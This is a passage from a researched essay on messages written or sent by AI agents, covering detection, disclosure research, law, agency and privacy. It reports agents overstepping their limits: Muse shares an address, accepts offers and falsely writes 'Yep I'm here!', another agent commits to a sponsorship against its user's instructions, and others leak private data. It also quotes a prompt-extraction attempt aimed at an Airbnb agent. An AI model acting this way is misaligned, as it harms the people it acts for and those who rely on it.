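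People sometimes use "AI-generated" simply to mean bad. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. AI authorship came up in 4.4% of all the reviews and in 35% of the reviews of books on generative AI. Some reviewers cited evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used the phrase as shorthand for shallow or formulaic writing. The reviews don't show whether a writer accused in this way used AI or just wrote a dull book.

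Dibia's summary of earlier research suggests that most readers can't reliably tell AI writing from human writing. In six experiments with 4,600 participants, people who tried to tell AI-written self-descriptions from human ones were right 50% to 52% of the time, and in other research training raised accuracy only to about 55%. People who use language models for writing every day do much better, at least on non-fiction. This is compatible with Zhu and Molnar's finding about frequent users, because the skilled readers were looking for AI, whereas Zhu and Molnar's participants didn't know there was anything to look for. Many people also overrate their skill. In WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, the researcher Callison-Burch says that people "think they are good about spotting AI when they know the telltale signs".

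Dolan quotes Molnar as saying that a growing number of students are suing colleges that failed or expelled them over suspected AI use. Molnar thinks that academics have become unusually vigilant, and that people elsewhere haven't.

Some writers might leave in mistakes to avoid seeming to have used AI. In *Does a typo prove you're human?* (Hindi, 2026), Nicole Ellison, who studies online communication, says that people in her past research took a typo in an online dating profile as a sign that the writer was uneducated or didn't care. Now, she says, a typo may suggest that you do care, "because you took the time to write it yourself".

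This is an expert's impression, and typos may not work for long as a sign of human writing. Anyone can tell a chatbot to misspell a word, so if readers came to reward typos, AI messages would soon contain them. Readers may also take typos as a sign of AI. According to Kadoma and colleagues, earlier research found that people read both grammatical errors and wordy language that way.

### What might give an agent away

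Almost all of this research concerns text that a person chose to send, but one Airbnb case does seem to involve an agent. Jacobs, in *Your Airbnb host might actually be AI*, describes a guest who was disputing the price of a rebooking near New York City. A screenshot that appeared online in April 2026 shows the guest telling the hosts to "output your instruction file" and asking for a French toast recipe. The reply, sent in the hosts' name, gave a recipe for "a big group breakfast", mentioned the property's two kitchens and returned to the price dispute.

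A host who used AI only to draft replies would presumably have noticed that this one was strange. So the guest learned that probably nobody was reading the messages, which their style alone could not have shown. But the guest must already have been suspicious to try the trick, and a better agent would have ignored it.

Reply speed is a more ordinary clue. A thoughtful 200-word answer that arrives ten seconds after a question, at three in the morning, is hard to explain unless an AI wrote it. But the helpline's clients became suspicious when replies were slow, and an agent can easily wait an hour before answering. No experiment has varied the speed of an agent's replies to see when recipients start to suspect that they come from an AI.

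An agent may also lack knowledge the two people share. If it can read its principal's email, it may know about a dinner they arranged in 2019 but not about the argument they had there. It could ask after a friend's mother the day after the friend told the principal in person that she had died. An unusually good memory might look just as odd if the principal never remembers birthdays. These are guesses, since no one has yet tested which lapses make people suspect an agent.

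The helpline's clients suspected people who repeated themselves and left questions unanswered. An agent with plenty of time and access to the whole correspondence can avoid both. Recipients who rely on these signs could therefore trust the agent and suspect a busy person who writes their own messages.

Suspicion may also spread from one message to the rest. Suppose a recipient learns that a friend has an agent and thinks it sends half of his messages. Under the averaging model, if she rates messages he wrote 6 and messages the agent wrote 3, she should now rate every message from him 4.5 unless something in it shows who wrote it. Each message he wrote himself would then lose 1.5 points. Whether people extend their doubts like this is untested, and being found out may do more harm in some other way.

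She could check whether he wrote the message by asking about something they have never put in writing. But if he did write it, he will realize from the question that she doubted it, and that is worse between friends than between strangers on a helpline. Phoning him might be better.

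## Disclosure by the sender and discovery by others

*Disclosure* is when the sender tells the recipient that AI wrote or sent a message. *Exposure* is when the recipient finds out in some other way, perhaps from a colleague, a news report or a reply that no person would have sent. In most experiments, senders who disclose lose some trust rather than gaining it for their honesty. This drop in the recipient's opinion of the sender is called the *disclosure penalty*.

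### Thirteen experiments on admitting to AI use

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found that disclosing AI use reduced trust in all thirteen experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), which involved more than 5,000 participants. The people who disclosed AI use included supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts and creative workers, and some experiments tested organisations such as investment funds. The researchers' summary, EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work*, lists tasks from routine emails and application letters to estimating tax refunds and designing advertisements. Participants included legal analysts, hiring managers, students and members of the public.

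Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives the size of the drop in three cases:

- Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after a disclosure.

These percentages are only a rough guide, because a percentage fall in a rating depends on where the scale starts. A fall from 5 to 4 is 20% on a scale that starts at 1. If the scale started at 0, the same answers would be 4 and 3, a fall of 25%.

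The experiments compared disclosure with silence. Recipients who are told nothing about AI generally assume a person wrote the message, so a sender who doesn't mention AI gets full credit for work it may have done. Senders who disclose lose that credit, which is part of the disclosure penalty.

The penalty appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so an employee can't avoid it by explaining that company policy requires disclosure. It also appeared when people already knew that AI was involved, so disclosure probably does more than reveal who did the work. Schilke and Reimann think disclosure also draws attention to a practice that people might otherwise not have questioned.

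People who liked technology or thought AI was accurate penalised disclosure less, but they still penalised it. Frequent use of AI made no difference, although in Nakano and colleagues' study, readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

Schilke and Reimann also tried gentler statements, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed its output. According to Ober, trust declined every time. It may have declined less than it would have after a blunter statement.

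Research on news readers also suggests that explanations don't help much. According to Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, learning that journalists had used AI affected readers more than any reassurance about why they had used it or whether people had checked the result. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a detailed disclosure lowered readers' trust, while a one-line disclosure left it about the same as no disclosure did. A long explanation may lower trust by making the use of AI harder to overlook.

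### Why disclosure lowers trust

Schilke and Reimann explain the penalty by *legitimacy*, the sense that someone's conduct is proper for the setting. Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), divide it into three judgments about the person who used AI:

- *typicality*, or whether this is how people normally do such work
- *commitment*, or whether the person is dedicated to the job
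- *authenticity*, or whether the person is being sincere and the work reflects their own judgment

The researchers first asked 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources had started using ChatGPT to screen job applicants. The 76 who found something inappropriate about this wrote about three kinds of legitimacy, and ChatGPT scored their answers for typicality, commitment and authenticity. Each judgment came up most in answers about the kind of legitimacy the theory had linked it to. But the questions had defined one kind as doing one's job properly and another as doing what is right and sincere, so it isn't surprising that people wrote about effort and sincerity. The other 54 people (42%) had no concerns, and the researchers didn't ask them why.

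In the experiment that followed, 94 participants imagined working in a warehouse and read a notice in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. One group saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the other saw only a loading wheel. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, or about 15% lower (0.46 standard deviations). The earlier experiments had similar results.

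Schilke and Reimann then estimated how much of the fall in trust each judgment accounted for. They multiplied the effect of disclosure on a judgment, such as how committed the director seemed, by the strength of that judgment's link with trust.

| Judgment | Estimated fall in trust through it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 0.37 | 0.16 to 0.61 |
| Authenticity | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.77 |
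| Commitment | 0.63 | 0.37 to 0.89 |

The estimates overlap and can't be added together, because each comes from a separate analysis and someone who thought the director insincere probably also thought him uncommitted. The figure for commitment is larger than the whole fall in trust (0.43). This implies that disclosure would have raised trust in the director by about 0.20 if it hadn't made him look less committed. Participants may have given him some credit for honesty, though with so few people this could easily be chance.

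The paper proposes that people make the judgments in sequence: they notice that using AI is unusual, which prompts them to ask whether the person is committed and sincere. The original data and a replication fit this account. But the researchers measured the three judgments without varying them independently, and they acknowledge that they can't establish the order. If they are right, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary, because fewer people will be prompted to question the person's commitment and sincerity.

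That could happen quickly for meeting requests. I doubt it will for condolences, since a recipient can care whether a friend was sincere even if everyone else's friends use AI too.

### When someone else reveals it

The thirteen experiments also compared disclosing AI use with being exposed, and exposure reduced trust more. Ober quotes Schilke as saying that a third party revealing someone's AI use is "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". The two researchers conclude in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) that being upfront may be the better policy.

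In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2025), Long, Oyewole and colleagues report an experiment on both disclosure and discovery with 1,500 US adults. Participants saw four public health messages from the Instagram account of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), on melanoma, strep throat, antibiotics and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, none of the messages involved AI. One group saw a badge and caption stating that AI had generated or edited the messages. A second group saw a statement that the CDC had not used AI, and a third saw nothing about AI. A final group saw the messages without a label, then read that news reports had found the CDC was using AI for messages like these and choosing not to disclose it.

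Disclosing the use of AI at the start lowered the credibility of the messages by 0.18 on a seven-point scale but had almost no effect on trust in the CDC, which fell by 0.01. When the use of AI was hidden and exposed later, trust in the CDC fell by 0.51.

Participants who saw a disclosure also learned less, according to a test with two questions on each message. Long and colleagues say that these participants knew 17% less of the content, but this seems to overstate the result, because their model estimates a 17% fall in the *odds* of a correct answer. Participants got about 79% of the questions right on average. From that level, a 17% fall in the odds would lower the score to about 76%, a difference of roughly a quarter of a question out of eight.

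The choice between "edited" and "generated" in the label made no significant difference. Long and colleagues contrast this with work by Altay and Gilardi, who found that people assume a news headline with an AI label was fully automated, and that the harm disappeared when researchers explained that AI had only helped. Headline readers were judging whether to believe and share a claim, though, and a recipient judging a friend may be harder to reassure.

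The exposure group learned both that the CDC had used AI and that it had decided to hide this, so we can't tell how much of the lost trust came from each. A principal who never thought to mention his agent hasn't decided to hide it, although the recipient may not believe him.

### A work email that nobody checked

Most of this evidence is about AI-assisted work. *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026) comes closer to studying messages sent by agents. Its 547 participants read a work email or a social media post in favour of remote working and learned that someone called JT had sent or posted it. The researchers then told them that JT had written it alone, that JT had used AI to refine it, or that an AI tool had written it "without any assistance or oversight by JT". Participants rated JT's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

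| Who wrote the text | Trust in JT, work email | Trust in JT, social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT with help from AI | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone, without oversight | 4.11 | 4.15 |

For the work email, help from AI made no significant difference to trust. When AI wrote the email without oversight, trust fell by 1.42 points, or about 1.1 standard deviations. This was more than twice the effect in the warehouse experiment. Participants were also much less likely to say they would use the information in the email. Colleagues may therefore accept AI assistance but still object to an email the sender had no part in.

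We can't attribute the whole difference to oversight, because AI also wrote more of the text in that version. Ratings also varied more from person to person when AI wrote alone. One participant thought JT believed in working from home whether or not AI had written the email.

Sahebi and colleagues also asked all participants about disclosure in general. Participants rated its importance at 5.40 out of 7 and predicted that learning someone had used AI would hardly change their view of a text (4.17, where 4 meant no change). The researchers call the contrast between these answers and the low ratings for AI-written texts a "disclosure paradox", because people want disclosure but respond to it with lower ratings.

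But the question was how they would view a text that someone had used AI to *help* write. That prediction was about right for work emails but wrong for social media posts, where help from AI lowered JT's rating by 0.79 points. The researchers say they inferred the paradox by comparing general opinions with ratings of JT, and didn't vary whether JT himself disclosed anything.

### Friends and colleagues

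The results apply most directly to colleagues who don't know each other well. Several experiments involved supervisors, subordinates or work emails, but the participants were judging people they had only just read about. Schilke and Reimann say it is an open question whether their findings hold in established relationships. A single admission of using AI should matter less to someone who has worked with the sender for five years, because she has plenty of other evidence about him.

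The figures for professors and firms are harder to transfer, and we can't learn much from them about what happens when a man admits that an agent wrote to his sister. Students expect a professor to do the grading as part of the job, and an investor mainly wants to know whether a firm will handle money competently and honestly.

Friends' longer history should reduce the loss of trust, but friends also send more of the emotional and personal messages where using AI does the most harm.

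Exposure is probably worse between friends. A client who discovers that a designer used AI can hire another designer, but a friend may go back over years of messages wondering which ones were real. She is also more likely to think that he should have told her. The newlywed who was hurt by her husband's ChatGPT vows found out without his telling her, so his silence may have hurt her as well as his use of AI. No experiment has compared disclosure with exposure among people who are actually close.

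### When concealment costs less

Senders who care only about keeping the recipient's trust face a choice between a smaller, certain loss and a larger one that may never happen. Let *d* be the trust they lose by disclosing, *e* the trust they lose if someone exposes them, and *p* the chance of exposure. Concealment costs them *p* × *e* on average, so it costs less than disclosure only while:

p < d ÷ e

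If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does (*d* = 1 and *e* = 2), senders who conceal lose less trust on average than those who disclose, as long as the chance of exposure is below one half.

The chance that a single message reveals the agent may be tiny, but the risk adds up when the agent writes repeatedly to the same person. If each message has an independent 5% chance of revealing the agent, the chance that at least one of *n* messages does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 48.7% after thirteen messages and 51.2% after fourteen. If the agent is going to send fourteen or more messages, the sender would do better to disclose at the start.

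| Chance of exposure per message | Message at which the total chance passes the limit, if exposure costs twice as much | The same, if exposure costs four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69th | 29th |
| 5% | 14th | 6th |
| 10% | 7th | 3rd |

None of these numbers is an estimate for real messages. With the figures from Long and colleagues for trust in the CDC, *d* ÷ *e* is 0.01 ÷ 0.51, so concealment would make sense only if the chance of exposure was below about 2%. But the estimate of 0.01 has a margin of error of about ±0.16, so the true limit could be as high as a third, or disclosure might have increased trust. The calculation also leaves out the loss of credibility for the messages themselves.

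The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The sender discloses once, and pays for it once.
- Concealment costs nothing unless someone exposes it.
- Exposure costs the same after one hidden message as after fifty.
- Each message is equally risky, whatever happened with the others.
- The sender cares only about the average loss, not about avoiding a very bad outcome.

The comparison between disclosure and concealment depends most on the assumption that disclosure reduces trust in the sender only once. If every disclosure reduced trust by another point, fourteen of them would reduce it by 14, while exposure could never reduce it by more than 2, so concealment would always look better. A single reduction is plausible when the same recipient hears repeatedly about the same agent, because she learns little new from the second notice.

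The argument for disclosure is less plausible when an agent writes once to each of fourteen strangers. The sender would lose some trust with every stranger by disclosing, while each stranger would have only a 5% chance of finding out otherwise. Concealment would therefore lose the sender less trust in every case, unless the strangers talked to each other or the story became public.

Other assumptions probably make concealment look safer than it is. Most people would be angrier about fifty hidden messages than about one, and someone who fears losing a friend may reasonably prefer a small, certain loss of trust to even a 20% chance of a serious breach.

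The formula also includes only the sender's possible losses. Suppose Anna's agent sends its yearly birthday greeting to Ruth, and Ruth writes back at length about her husband's death because she thinks Anna will read it. If Anna never opens the reply, Ruth hasn't confided in anyone, even if she never finds out. Anna owes Ruth some honesty about who is reading, and a low chance of being found out doesn't reduce that obligation.

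### How an agent can disclose itself

An agent could add a signature to each message, give a notice at first contact, or write under its own name from its own address. No experiment seems to have compared these options, but the earlier findings give some reasons to prefer one over another.

A recipient can learn from a signature such as "Anna's AI agent wrote this and she hasn't read it" how that particular message was written. The signature also stays with the message if the recipient forwards it. But some people overlook statements that AI wrote a text. When Sahebi and colleagues told one group that AI alone had written the text, about one in six people in that group still answered that a human had written it. A signature that appears under every message, including the emails Anna writes herself, is worse because recipients can't use it to tell which ones her agent wrote.

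A notice at first contact could state that an AI agent handles some of Anna's correspondence. It interrupts people only once, which suits a long exchange about deliveries. However, recipients cannot tell from it whether Anna or the agent wrote a later message, and anyone who joins the conversation afterwards may never see it.

Because of this ambiguity, a recipient who knows only that an agent sends some of the principal's messages may discount the ones he wrote himself, as the averaging model predicts. If she could tell the messages apart, she would rate his higher and the agent's lower. Her average rating would be the same, but she would give full credit to the letter he wrote when her father was ill.

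Giving the agent a separate name and address is the most reliable way to disclose its involvement, because recipients can see who is writing before they open the message. The name has to make clear that the agent is an AI and whose agent it is. If Anna's agent signed itself "Sophie", recipients might reasonably think Anna had hired a human assistant. A separate address also makes the agent easy to ignore or filter out, which is convenient for recipients but a disadvantage for the principal.

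Whatever its form, a disclosure should make clear whether the principal read the message. "Written with AI" could describe either a draft that Anna corrected or an email she never saw. Sahebi's participants reacted very differently to help from AI and to AI working without oversight.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, takes part of the decision about disclosure away from the sender. It requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, a notice buried in terms and conditions or readable only by machines is not enough.

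The duty to disclose covers agents that handle correspondence, make bookings or negotiate with people on someone's behalf. DLA Piper (2026) explains that such an agent must disclose both that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. A message that only says "I am an AI assistant" would therefore be incomplete.

This duty falls on the *provider*, normally the company that develops the agent and offers it under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that providers must make sure everyone who interacts with the system is informed, whoever is using it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

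A private person who uses an agent to write to friends has no duty under Article 50. The Act's definition of *deployers*, those who use AI systems under their own authority, excludes personal, non-professional use. The duty to announce an agent belongs to the provider, who has to build the notice into the agent. If Anna and Ruth live in France and Anna uses a commercial agent to write to Ruth, the agent should tell Ruth that it is an AI, whether or not Anna wants it to.

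It is less clear what happens if Anna builds the agent herself. The definition of a provider includes individuals who develop a system and put it into service under their own name, but the Commission's examples are companies and public authorities.

The Act can apply to a provider outside the EU if people use its system's output in the EU, but the Commission says that incidental or unforeseeable use shouldn't be enough on its own. So if an agent sold only in the United States occasionally emails someone in Paris, its provider might not fall under the Act.

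Article 50 has two other rules about text, neither of which would help Ruth much. Providers must mark AI-generated text in machine-readable form, except when the AI only helps with standard editing. According to the European Commission (2026), this rule has applied since 2 December 2026 to systems on the market before August. Ruth wouldn't see such a mark unless her software checked for it. Deployers must also label AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. That exception resembles the argument from endorsement.

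The duty to announce an agent probably doesn't cover drafts. If a chatbot writes an email and the user sends it, the AI has interacted with the user but not directly with the recipient. Leaving drafts out makes some sense when the user reads them. But a user could also have an agent prepare forty emails, then send them himself without opening them. The recipients would know no more about what he had read than if the agent had sent them.

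California's bot law, enacted in 2018 as Senate Bill 1001 and in force since July 2019, puts the duty on the person who uses the bot. As enacted, it forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the user also intends to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A user who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable.

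A private individual can break this law, for example by using a disguised bot to lie about a car they are selling. But the law defines a bot as an automated account for which substantially all the actions are not the result of a person. An agent that shares its principal's account and writes only some of the messages sent from it may not meet that definition. Thanks, apologies and birthday greetings between friends fall outside the law because nobody is selling anything or asking for a vote.

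## What an agent may promise or reveal, and who is blamed

A recipient who knows that a message is from an AI agent still has to decide whether to rely on it. If the agent accepts her price, gives her an address or promises delivery by Friday, she needs to know whether the principal will stand by what it wrote. That depends on the agent's *authority*, which is what the principal allows it to say, promise or reveal.

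"Permitted" can mean what the principal wants the agent to do, what the software's settings allow, or what the principal appears to the recipient to have permitted. The settings may allow more than the principal had in mind, and the recipient can see neither his intentions nor his settings. With a human assistant, the three are usually similar, because an assistant who isn't sure whether to give out her boss's home address will ask him, while an AI agent with a broad permission may send it without asking.

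### Matt Robb's keyboard

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. Muse accepted a low offer for a keyboard, arranged a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address, all without Robb's knowledge. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, takes the times from a message in which Muse later told Robb what had happened:

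- At about 9:15 pm the buyer reached Robb's building. He messaged several times, but nobody came down.
- At 9:27 Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!"
- At 9:38 the buyer left, and he gave Robb a negative rating.

Muse then apologised to the buyer in Robb's name and suggested rearranging the pickup. Robb found out only late that night.

He later learned that Muse had shared his address under an "always allow" permission. According to the Associated Press, he had granted it when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had assumed Muse would still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer. Muse also seems to have suggested that he would sell another item for $100 below the minimum he had set.

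| What Muse did | What Robb meant to permit | What the settings permitted | What a buyer could reasonably believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a low offer | Only after checking with him | Apparently yes, under "always allow" | Robb had agreed to the price |
| Gave out his address | Only after checking with him | Yes, under "always allow" | Robb was expecting a visit |
| Wrote "Yep I'm here!" | Nothing like it | Sending messages, but no setting could make this one true | Robb was at home |
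| Suggested $100 below the minimum | No | Negotiating, but Robb's instructions ruled out this price | The lower price was available |

The buyer had good reason to believe everything in the messages, because they came from Robb's account and sellers normally set their own prices and know whether they are at home.

Robb's permission matters more for the price than for "Yep I'm here!" If he had authorised Muse to accept offers, its acceptance would have counted as his. But his permission could not have made "Yep I'm here!" true if he wasn't at home.

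David Singleton, who works on Muse, wrote on X that he had contacted Robb to investigate, and that in similar cases Meta had consistently found Muse to be "following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer had arrived. They could both be right, since Robb had given general permission in advance but never agreed to this particular sale. Meta later acknowledged that the $100 discrepancy was Muse's error, but made no further comment to the Associated Press.

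Robb's assumption that Muse would check first seems common. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, for five everyday tasks. In one, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it from a test account without showing it to the student. The students rated their trust in the agent at 3.10 out of 5 for this task, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the others. They rated their wish for it to ask before acting at 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the others.

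All 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have stopped for a person to review the text. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*. A person may think the agent did the job well but still regret that it acted without asking.

The study was small, and the students also thought the email was the agent's least successful task, which could explain some of the lost trust. Still, if people can tell an agent to send an email and still want to see it first, a tap on "always allow" is poor evidence of what they meant to permit.

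### A sponsorship nobody could pay for

Sebastian Heyneman's agent went against his instructions, whereas Robb's used a permission he had misunderstood. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), reprinted from a March 2026 New York Times article, reports that Heyneman, who runs a tiny startup in San Francisco, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. One evening in January he asked his agent to arrange it and went to bed. The agent looked up people connected with the event, texted them, and had a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland.

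Heyneman's AI agent got him a speaking spot at an event, but it had also agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. When he told the organisers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him from the event, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 just to attend.

Andrew Lee, whose company built the agent, suggests letting a bot draft any number of emails but requiring it to check with the user before sending one. A user who read each draft would have noticed the 24,000 francs.

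The evidence for two other incidents is weaker. In Asia Business Daily's *I Never Sent That*, a user of Google's Gemini claimed that it had texted an acquaintance a "declaration of illegal entry" into China, which it had written while discussing a hypothetical scenario with the user. The user said that Gemini asked for confirmation and sent the text even though they replied, "Why would you send that?" Google said the user may have selected "Yes" on the confirmation screen. Nobody has established which account is correct.

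The other report, OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, is an AI-generated summary in a public database of AI incidents. According to the summary, Instinct, an AI assistant that Spear Street Technology was testing privately in San Francisco, sent emails without users' consent and kept accessing their inboxes after they had revoked access. The database lists the case as a hazard because nobody had documented any actual harm.

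### Actual and apparent authority

Long before AI agents existed, courts had to decide when one person's words bind another. In the United States, the rules come mainly from state court decisions, which the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, explain that a legal agency relationship begins when a principal shows that he wants an agent to act for him and the agent agrees. The principal keeps the right to control what the agent does. If the agent acts within its authority, the principal bears the consequences, including those of the agent's mistakes.

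Under the Restatement, an agent has *actual authority* to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. It has *apparent authority* if the person it deals with reasonably believes the agent has permission because of something the principal said or did.

Suppose a shop owner puts an assistant behind the counter and privately tells her never to give discounts. If she gives a customer 10% off, she has no actual authority to do so, but the owner may well have to honour the price, because he put her in a job that often includes giving discounts and the customer couldn't have known about the instruction. But if a stranger in the street claims to work for the shop and offers the same discount, the owner doesn't have to honour it, because he did nothing to make the claim believable.

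Neither kind of authority depends on what the principal privately had in mind. If Robb expected Muse to check with him first but never expressed this, his expectation would therefore count for little against an "always allow" permission.

Heyneman had told his agent not to do what it did, so it would have lacked actual authority. Whether it had apparent authority would depend on what Heyneman had done that the businessman could see, such as letting the agent write from his accounts. The agent's assurance that Heyneman would pay wouldn't be enough to establish apparent authority.

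Robb's case fits these rules less well. Apparent authority depends on someone believing that an agent has its principal's permission, and a buyer who thinks he is chatting with Robb himself has no such belief. A court could avoid this problem by treating Muse as Robb's tool. Under the Restatement's commentary, computer programs are instruments of the people who use them, and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets software form a contract for someone who hasn't reviewed what it did. Robb lives in Canada and Heyneman's agent dealt with someone in Switzerland, so the American rules only illustrate how such cases might go.

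Cheong and colleagues give three reasons why AI agents fit the law of agency poorly:

- The law assumes one principal and one agent. But the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer of the app and the user all influence what an AI agent does, and the user can't see or change most of it.
- A legal agent owes the principal loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. An AI agent can't reliably provide these. For example, it may follow instructions hidden in a document that someone else sent.
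- The law keeps human agents in line partly by making them pay for the harm they do. An AI agent has no money, reputation or freedom to lose.

Their paper is mainly about protecting the user, but the last problem also affects the recipient. A human agent who misleads someone can be personally liable to that person, so a customer misled by an estate agent may have a claim against the agent as well as the seller. Someone misled by an AI agent can't recover anything from the software. She has to pursue either the principal, who may be as surprised as she is, or a technology company she has no contract with.

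### Being bound and being trusted

Even when the law is clear, it settles only who owes what. A court might order Robb to sell the keyboard at the low price, but the buyer might still decide never to deal with him again. A court might also find that Heyneman owed nothing, but that would do little to reassure the businessman who had negotiated at length with Heyneman's agent. The Star mentions no legal claim against Heyneman. The organisers threatened to exclude him, which they could do whether or not he was legally bound.

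A principal can sometimes gain trust by doing more than the law requires. If Muse had no authority to offer the second item at $100 below the minimum, and Robb sold it at that price anyway, the buyer would learn that Robb keeps promises made in his name even when they cost him money. The buyer would learn much less if Robb honored the price only after receiving a letter from a lawyer.

The law is also little help when the loss is small. The keyboard buyer lost an evening, but people don't usually sue over 23 minutes spent outside a building, so he used the remedy he had and left a bad rating.

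### What friends wrote in confidence

An agent that answers someone's email has to read messages from other people, who may never have agreed to this. The Associated Press quotes Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, as saying that the agent is "also reading what your friends and family sent you".

Suppose Ruth emails Anna to say that she is thinking of leaving her job, and Anna agrees to keep it quiet. Anna can let her agent read her inbox, but doing so doesn't release her from her promise to Ruth. If the agent declines a lunch invitation from Ruth's manager by explaining that Anna is helping Ruth with job applications, Anna has broken that promise without knowing it.

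Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, studied how people feel when an agent passes on private information. They gave 169 people in the United States ten scenarios each, drawn from a set of 60. Each participant played the sender, the recipient or, where the information was about a third person, that person. Half were told that a person was sharing the information. The other half were asked whether they would feel comfortable if an AI assistant "automatically shared" it, so this is one of the few experiments on something close to an agent-sent message.

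For each scenario, participants said yes or no to nine versions of the message, which varied in detail and in how clearly they identified the person. In a scenario about a survivor of domestic violence, the vaguest version was "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The most revealing version named her as Emily and said she jogged at the park every morning, had been to a meeting at Haven of Hope and had started therapy.

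Overall, participants were not significantly less willing to accept messages from an AI agent. But they objected more to identifying details when an agent shared them. The changes were largest for recipients:

| Version of the message | Change in recipients' acceptance when an agent shared the sender's own information | Change when an agent shared someone else's |
|---|---|---|
| Names the person, at any level of detail | 28 to 30 points lower | 13 to 15 points lower |
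| No identifying details, moderately detailed | No significant change | 16 points higher |
| No identifying details, very detailed | No significant change | 14 points higher |

Recipients may have disliked learning intimate facts about a named person from software. It is harder to say why they were more comfortable with detailed anonymous stories from an agent. Perhaps such a story feels less like gossip when no person chose to tell it. These figures come from an exploratory analysis, so they need to be replicated.

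When someone else's agent shared people's information, those people showed no significant change for any version. They may mind the disclosure much more than who or what makes it. If so, Ruth would take little comfort in knowing that Anna hadn't personally told anyone.

An agent would also struggle to learn a general rule about what is acceptable. On average, two people with the same role, scenario and type of sender gave the same answer for only 59% of the versions, so Anna's agent would need to know what Ruth in particular would mind.

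The experiment measured comfort with imaginary messages, not trust in the person whose agent sent them. Guo and colleagues also chose scenarios that violated ordinary privacy norms, so we can't learn much from the results about harmless news. In the AI condition, the assistant found the information, wrote the message and sent it, so we can't separate the effect of sending a message the user hasn't read from the effect of having AI write it.

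Real agents do reveal private information. A 2026 study by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and UCLA, which PPC Land describes, examined 44,588 posts by 10,659 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The researchers used a language model to look for personal information about the agents' owners and found it in 14% of the posts; 34.6% of the agents had revealed some at least once. One agent disclosed its owner's severe haemophilia and fifteen-year withdrawal from benzodiazepines, neither of which appeared in the owner's public Twitter history.

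Most of the disclosures were less serious than this. About three-quarters of the revealing posts mentioned the owner's work, 12.2% mentioned finances and 2.4% mentioned health. The 14% counts only posts that the model flagged with high confidence. Human checkers judged 12% of the ones they reviewed to be false alarms, but they also found that most of the less confident flags were real disclosures, so the true share was probably higher. The agents in the sample had written only about four posts each on average, and an agent that handles someone's correspondence writes far more.

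Moltbook posts are public, and its users were early adopters with an interest in AI and cryptocurrency, so the rate for private emails could be quite different. An agent writing to one person might reveal less because fewer topics come up, or more because it has the relevant emails open.

Agents whose writing more closely resembled their owners' in subject and style were slightly more likely to reveal private details. The researchers think agents pick up both the resemblance and the details from conversations and files during ordinary use. An owner who wants an agent to sound like him may therefore have to let it learn things he doesn't want it to repeat.

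Other people can also get an agent to reveal confidential information. Cheong and colleagues cite research by Shapira and others in which agents disclosed 124 emails after someone other than the owner claimed the request was urgent. The emails contained sensitive information, such as medical records and bank accounts. In another case, an agent recognised that it should consult its owner about a stranger's request, then complied without doing so. A human assistant might also believe a false emergency, but would probably question why the caller needed so many emails.

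### When AI absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can similarly absorb blame that might otherwise fall on the system or its makers. Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung found that AI can also take blame that would otherwise fall on a person.

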